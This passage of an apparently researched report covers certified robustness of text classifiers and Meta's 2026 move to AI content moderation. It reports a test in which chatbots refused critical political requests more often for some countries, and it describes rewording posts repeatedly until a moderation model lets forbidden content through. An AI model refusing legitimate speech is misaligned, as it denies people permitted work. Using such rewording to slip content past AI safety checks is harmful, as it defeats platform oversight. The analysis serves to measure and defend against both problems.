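The loss of accuracy depends on how widely the evidence is spread through the text. When Huang and colleagues raised the minimum deletion rate from 50% to 95%, accuracy on spam fell only from 98.2% to 97.7%, evidently because a few scattered words are enough to recognise spam, while the average radius grew from 0.53 to 11.58. On Yelp, where the model has to tell four stars from five, the same change lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 48.4% and raised the radius only from 0.16 to 1.41.

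None of the four tasks involves hate speech or abusive comments. In the collection that Xu and colleagues used, hate speech averaged 23 words, so a 90% deletion rate would leave two or three. Results for such comments would probably be closer to those for Yelp than to those for spam, and could be worse.

Huang and colleagues also ran five common searches against the smoothed model, using 200 texts from each of three collections. On film reviews, its accuracy fell from 86–89% to 49–67%. The certificates cover fewer than three edits per review on average, so these flips don't contradict them. The accuracy of a model retrained to resist altered texts, but without certificates, fell to between 6% and 74%, depending on the search. On spam, the smoothed model's accuracy never fell below 93%.

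### Synonyms instead of gaps

Masks and deletions leave broken sentences that a language model may misread. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with synonyms instead. A language model first shortens the text to its most important words. The program then makes many copies with randomly chosen words swapped for synonyms, and groups them by meaning. It keeps only the largest group, on the assumption that copies whose meaning has changed will be scattered among the smaller ones. It then takes a vote among the labels of the remaining copies.

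The certificate resembles the one for masks. If s of the n words in each copy stay as they were, the chance that at least one of d changed words is among them is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. With two labels, the decision is certified if p − γΔ is above 0.5. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how reliably the synonyms restore the meaning.

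The radius depends heavily on γ. For a 20-word text with two words left unchanged in each copy and a score of 0.99, the radius is 5 if γ is 1, but 16 if γ is 0.5. Hardly any decision should survive replacing 16 of 20 words. Unlike a mask, a synonym depends on the word it replaces, so copies of two different texts may differ even when the program has replaced every changed word. If γ is an estimate rather than a proven limit, the radius is also an estimate.

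The radius applies to the shortened text, not the original. Changing one word of the original might lead the language model to keep different words, so the two shortened versions could differ in several places. A radius of three therefore does not guarantee that the decision will survive every three-word edit a user might make to the original.

### The cost of a certified decision

Nobody can calculate the smoothed score exactly, because a 100-word text has 2^100 possible patterns of hidden words. The program estimates the score from a sample of copies and uses a cautious lower limit in place of p. If all n sampled copies receive the label "harmful", the true score is at least 0.01^(1/n) with 99% confidence. For 459 copies, this limit is 0.99.

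Certifying a larger radius requires a score closer to 1, and proving such a score takes far more copies. At the settings Chen and colleagues used for their test of whole requests, certifying two hidden-token substitutions takes at least 461 copies, all labelled harmful. Certifying three takes about 4,800 copies, and certifying four takes about 85,000. They used a million copies for each request, and computing all their certificates took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

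The confidence level applies to each text separately. Huang and colleagues work at 95%, so up to one certificate in 20 could be wrong. An operator who wants fewer errors has to accept smaller radii or process more copies of each text.

*AdaptDel* runs the model 5,000 times per text, 1,000 times to reach a decision and 4,000 times to certify it. This took 2.1 to 4.1 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 9 to 15 seconds for an earlier method based on masks. An operator could skip the certification runs for most texts, but not the decision runs, because the smoothed decision is a vote over the model's outputs on the sampled copies. At three seconds per text, a platform that certified a million comments a day would need about 35 processors running continuously to use RoBERTa, and many more to use a guard model with billions of parameters.

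## Meta's AI moderation in 2026 and the cost of unstable decisions

A platform with billions of posts can hardly run a model thousands of times on each one to certify the model's decision. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tests its models before using them and checks samples of their decisions afterwards. In 2026 it gave language models a much larger role in moderation, so the stability of their decisions matters to a very large number of people.

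### What Meta announced

The Oversight Board (2024), an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, wrote that machines already made most of the company's moderation decisions. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation. The new systems would cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages.

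Meta supported the plan with results from early tests. One system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Meta selected these successes, and its announcement gives no results for hate speech or harassment, where the verdict often depends on a few words.

In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to let AI take the lead only after it has consistently outperformed existing methods in all tests. Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. People still write the policies and make the final decision when someone appeals against a disabled account, but Meta does not promise that they will do so for appeals over a single post.

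Meta may have been well into replacing reviewers before the announcement. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a June 2026 Financial Times report that language models had taken over about half of all human moderation requests in 2025. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper expected the change to save billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputed that cost was the reason and cited better quality.

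### The employees' account and Meta's reply

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who were worried about the change. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the employees said the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said it had become much harder to reach someone at the company who could correct a mistake.

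Accounts of the staff cuts differ. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) reports that some have half or a third.

Meta replied that users could appeal and that, on average, its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more actual violations. It attributed both figures to its "latest tests", but it had already given them in response to the Financial Times in June. Either a new round of tests produced the same results or the figures were at least five months old.

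Nobody outside Meta has verified these results. Infobae reports that they come from internal tests, and that the material it consulted does not show how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. The employees' account is also hard to check because they spoke anonymously and gave no error rates.

Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors online censorship, documented 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The increase could mean that Meta made more mistakes, or that more people knew where to report them. Infobae points out that the records do not prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. They do suggest that appeals often go unanswered. Across all platforms, Repro Uncensored knew of 296 appealed cases and had a documented response for only 98.

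Meta and its employees could both be right, because a system can make fewer mistakes than people overall but more on satire or in less common languages.

### What an average leaves out

Meta's statement gives no error rate for its human reviewers. A 13% reduction in errors could therefore mean a fall from 10% to 8.7% of decisions, or from 2% to 1.74%.

A lower error rate does not guarantee fewer wrongful removals either. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that if accuracy stays the same and removals increase, wrongful removals increase too. Suppose the share of removals that are wrong falls by 13%. If total removals rise by 10%, wrongful removals still fall by about 4%, but if the total rises by more than 15%, they increase. If a model can review far more posts than people can, it could also remove far more.

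Averages can also hide large differences between languages. An older Meta system for detecting terrorist content incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, according to leaked company documents cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

The average is even less useful for showing how much decisions depend on wording. Suppose that people misjudge 100 of 1,000 posts and two AI systems each misjudge 87, which is 13% fewer. The first system makes the same 87 mistakes however the posts are phrased. If every writer had said the same thing in other words, the second system would have judged its 87 misjudged posts correctly and misjudged 87 others, so 174 of its decisions depend on phrasing.

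Meta publishes its precision, the share of its actions against posts that were correct, which it estimates by having people label a sample (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, which means an estimated 9% of actions on Facebook were mistakes.

The figures for the third quarter of 2025 were "more than 90%" for Facebook and "more than 87%" for Instagram. Social Media Today objected that a platform that removes less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. This explains a fall in the number of mistakes better than a rise in precision, because precision is the share of Meta's actions that were correct. But precision would also rise if Meta stopped acting on borderline posts, where mistakes are probably most common. The figures combine decisions by people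 and machines, so they can't confirm the claim of 13% fewer mistakes.

The enforcement report contains better evidence that language models can help. The estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the fall to language models that caught material its earlier systems had missed.

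None of these measures is a flip rate, and neither the enforcement report nor Meta's explanations of precision and wrongful removals include one. To measure precision, people judge a post as its writer worded it, without checking whether a reworded version would have received the same decision. Meta says it checks models for consistency before using them, but it doesn't say whether those checks include rewording.

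It is not yet clear whether another large platform publishes a flip rate. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* notes that platforms have often refused to give details of their automated systems.

### Two illustrations of the cost

The two calculations below use invented numbers and do not estimate what happens on Meta's platforms.

In the first illustration, a platform makes 10 million decisions a day, and rewording the post would change 0.25% of them, or 25,000. The larger Llama Guard reversed its confident "safe" verdicts on chatbot answers at the same rate after ordinary paraphrasing, but the rate for a platform's posts could be very different.

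Some of these 25,000 unstable decisions are correct. If rewording a post flips the verdict without changing the meaning, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, but the original post may have received the right one. Most mistakes might also be unrelated to wording. If people misjudged 5% of the 10 million posts and the model made 13% fewer mistakes, the model would still make 435,000 mistakes a day. The unstable decisions could account for at most 6% of them.

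At this flip rate, a platform would gain more from correcting the model's other mistakes than from making its decisions more stable. That would change if ordinary differences in style flipped 6% of the decisions, as the least disruptive style did for one guard's confident "safe" verdicts. The platform would then make 600,000 unstable decisions a day.

In the second illustration, someone tries to publish a post that the rules forbid by submitting up to 20 altered versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A system that stops 95% of single attempts would therefore fail to stop most people willing to make 20.

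Real attempts are not independent, because all 20 versions express the same message and usually go to the same model. Their chances of passing all depend on how close the original's score is to the threshold. Suppose half the forbidden posts have no chance of passing and the other half have a 10% chance per version. The average chance is still 5%, but with 20 versions only 44% of posts get through (half of 1 − 0.9^20). In the extreme case, 5% of posts always pass and the rest never do, so extra versions get no more posts through.

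Writers can also learn from rejected attempts, which makes later versions more likely to pass. But the platform can restrict an account after repeated violations, which leaves fewer attempts. The 64% could therefore be too high or too low.

Unstable decisions favour writers who keep trying. Someone who deliberately breaks the rules may post many versions of a comment, and the chance that at least one of them flips the decision is higher than the average-case flip rate. Someone who writes an innocent comment usually posts it once, so they face something like the average-case rate, and they may not know that another wording would have been accepted.

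### Human reviewers and a shared model

People are inconsistent too, so it would be unfair to compare a model with a reviewer who always gives the same answer. When Meta estimates precision, it may ask two people to label the same post and a third to decide if they disagree. *Precision* does not give the rate of disagreement, which would show how consistent human moderation is.

Research on other kinds of text gives only a rough idea of how often moderators disagree. In the single-word experiments by Xu and colleagues, two readers disagreed about roughly one altered text in five. Moderators have detailed rules and training, which should reduce disagreement, but they also judge sarcasm and insults, which are harder to classify than news topics.

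Meta's experience suggests that human standards can shift noticeably. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to new reviewer training and procedures, which affected how people labelled the samples, so the content itself may hardly have changed.

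Disagreement between reviewers is also different from a reviewer changing their verdict when a post is reworded. Two people may disagree about a post even if each would give the same verdict on any paraphrase of it. A fair comparison would show people and models the same original and reworded posts, and measure how often the verdicts of each changed.

Even if people and a model had the same error rate, their mistakes would follow different patterns. Suppose a harmless phrase appears in 1,000 posts. If a different person reviews each post and has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it, they will wrongly remove 100 posts on average, and usually between 80 and 120. If a single model always treats the phrase the same way and has a 10% chance of misjudging it, the expected number of mistakes is also 100, but the model will misjudge either none of the posts or all 1,000.

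Real cases are less extreme. Reviewers share rules and training, so their mistakes are not fully independent, and a model's verdict also depends on the other words in each post. But a phrase that misleads the model can still affect its verdicts on many posts. If people from one community use that phrase far more than others do, the model may misjudge their posts more often than its low average error rate suggests.

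A fault in a shared system can also affect many users before anyone notices. Meta reports that a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025. Meta doesn't say whether a language model was involved, and ordinary software can fail in the same way.

Replacing the model is another shared risk. The Financial Times reported that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation but then told staff to switch to Muse Spark, its own model. Even if both models are equally accurate, the switch may have changed many decisions. Meta could measure this by running both models on the same posts and publishing how many decisions differ.

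ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* observes that most platforms adapt an existing language model rather than develop their own, so choices made in training one model affect moderation on several platforms. If one platform wrongly removes a post, another may remove it too.

A shared model also has advantages. It is more likely than a large group of reviewers to treat identical posts alike, and once engineers find a mistake, they can correct it everywhere at once. But the training data may not help them find it, because Meta's models learn from past decisions by human reviewers, and a mistake that most reviewers made may look like the correct answer.

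### Reporting and appeals

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires companies to disclose indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation (Article 15). Very large platforms must report twice a year and break these indicators down by official EU language (Article 42). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company moved its transparency reports to a half-yearly schedule in 2026 to match the timing of such requirements.

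An error rate for each language would show some of the differences hidden by Meta's worldwide average. But the Act's reporting rules don't require platforms to test or report how often rewording changes a decision.

The appeal rules help more directly. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a post to give reasons and state whether it used automation. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain for free, and the platform may not decide the complaint by automation alone. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, but a person need not decide every case. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform.

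An appeal can correct a wrongful removal caused by wording, because a human reviewer can consider what the writer meant. But appeals can't be used to measure how common such cases are, since each writer sees only one verdict and many never appeal. They also don't help people who don't know the platform acted against them. One insider told the Financial Times that Meta's models still "shadow-ban" harmless content, which means making it less visible without telling the writer.

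In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's four co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits of Meta's plan, such as fewer wrongful removals and less disturbing work for reviewers. They asked Meta to publish its test results and to audit the models' actual performance regularly. In June 2026, the Board recommended clearer explanations for disabled accounts and better appeals, with human review in difficult cases.

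The Board also ran its own tests, though on chatbots rather than moderation systems. It asked ten commercial models to write critical material about governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34% of requests about countries with restrictive ones, according to the summary reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). A similar test for moderation could vary a post's wording while keeping its meaning constant.

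On 1 October, the Oversight Board announced research to guide companies on using language models in moderation, titled *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, warns in its response, also titled *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make hateful posts look harmless. A test that counted only wrongful removals would miss this problem.

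EFF is mainly concerned with lawful speech. In July 2026 it published eight recommendations. It wants automation to help human moderators, not replace them, and it wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly. It also wants companies to disclose when they use automation and to audit it regularly for bias, especially in less common languages and conflict zones. Those audits could test whether rewording a post changes the decision, since people in different communities often express the same idea differently.

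### Which decisions need a second check

*Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports workshops in which 33 practitioners agreed that good moderation is both consistent and sensitive to context. A model is best suited to working alone where context matters little and mistakes are easy to reverse. The division below is one way to apply this.

| Decision | Who could make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
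| Remove exact copies of material that people have already judged | software alone, except where new context may matter | the wording does not vary |
| Block mass spam and obvious scams | model alone, with an appeal to a person | delay helps the scammer, and people can restore a wrongly blocked post |
| Remove a post that may be satire, quotation or political argument | person, after the model flags it | the surrounding context may change the verdict |
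| Remove a post whose reworded version the model would allow | person | the model's two verdicts conflict |
| Disable an account or report someone to the police | person | a mistake can cause serious harm |

The case for giving models more of these decisions is strongest where people would otherwise have to look at disturbing material all day. EFF acknowledges that automation can spare reviewers some of this work, though the people who label training data may face the same material. A threat or scam can also spread while it waits for human review. If Meta's 13% figure holds for a particular kind of post, sending every such post to a person could increase the number of mistakes.

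These are good reasons not to require human review of every removal, but they don't justify relying on an average. An operator needs to know the error rate and flip rate for each type of post and each language before deciding where a model can act alone. The Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards EFF supports, allow companies to use automation only when they have sufficiently high confidence in its quality and accuracy.

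The platform could also use rewording to choose which posts need human review. It would run the model on the original and two paraphrases, and send the post to a reviewer if the verdicts differed. In the first illustration, this would produce up to 25,000 cases a day. If each reviewer handled 200 a day, the platform would need 125 reviewers, but at a flip rate of 6% it would need 3,000 reviewers. Judging three versions would also triple the number of model runs, and the platform would have to pay for the paraphrases. Checking only proposed removals would reduce these costs, but would miss harmful posts that the model had wrongly allowed.

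This check may send a post to a reviewer unnecessarily if a paraphrase changes the post's meaning. It also misses posts where the model makes the same mistake on all three versions, so reviewers would also have to judge a random sample of posts for which all three versions received the same decision.

The human check needs enough time and staff to be more than a formality. A reviewer who sees the model's verdict first and has only a few seconds for each post may simply accept it. The platform could ask for the reviewer's own label before showing the model's. It could also hide posts that threaten immediate harm until the reviewer decides, and leave most others visible in the meantime.
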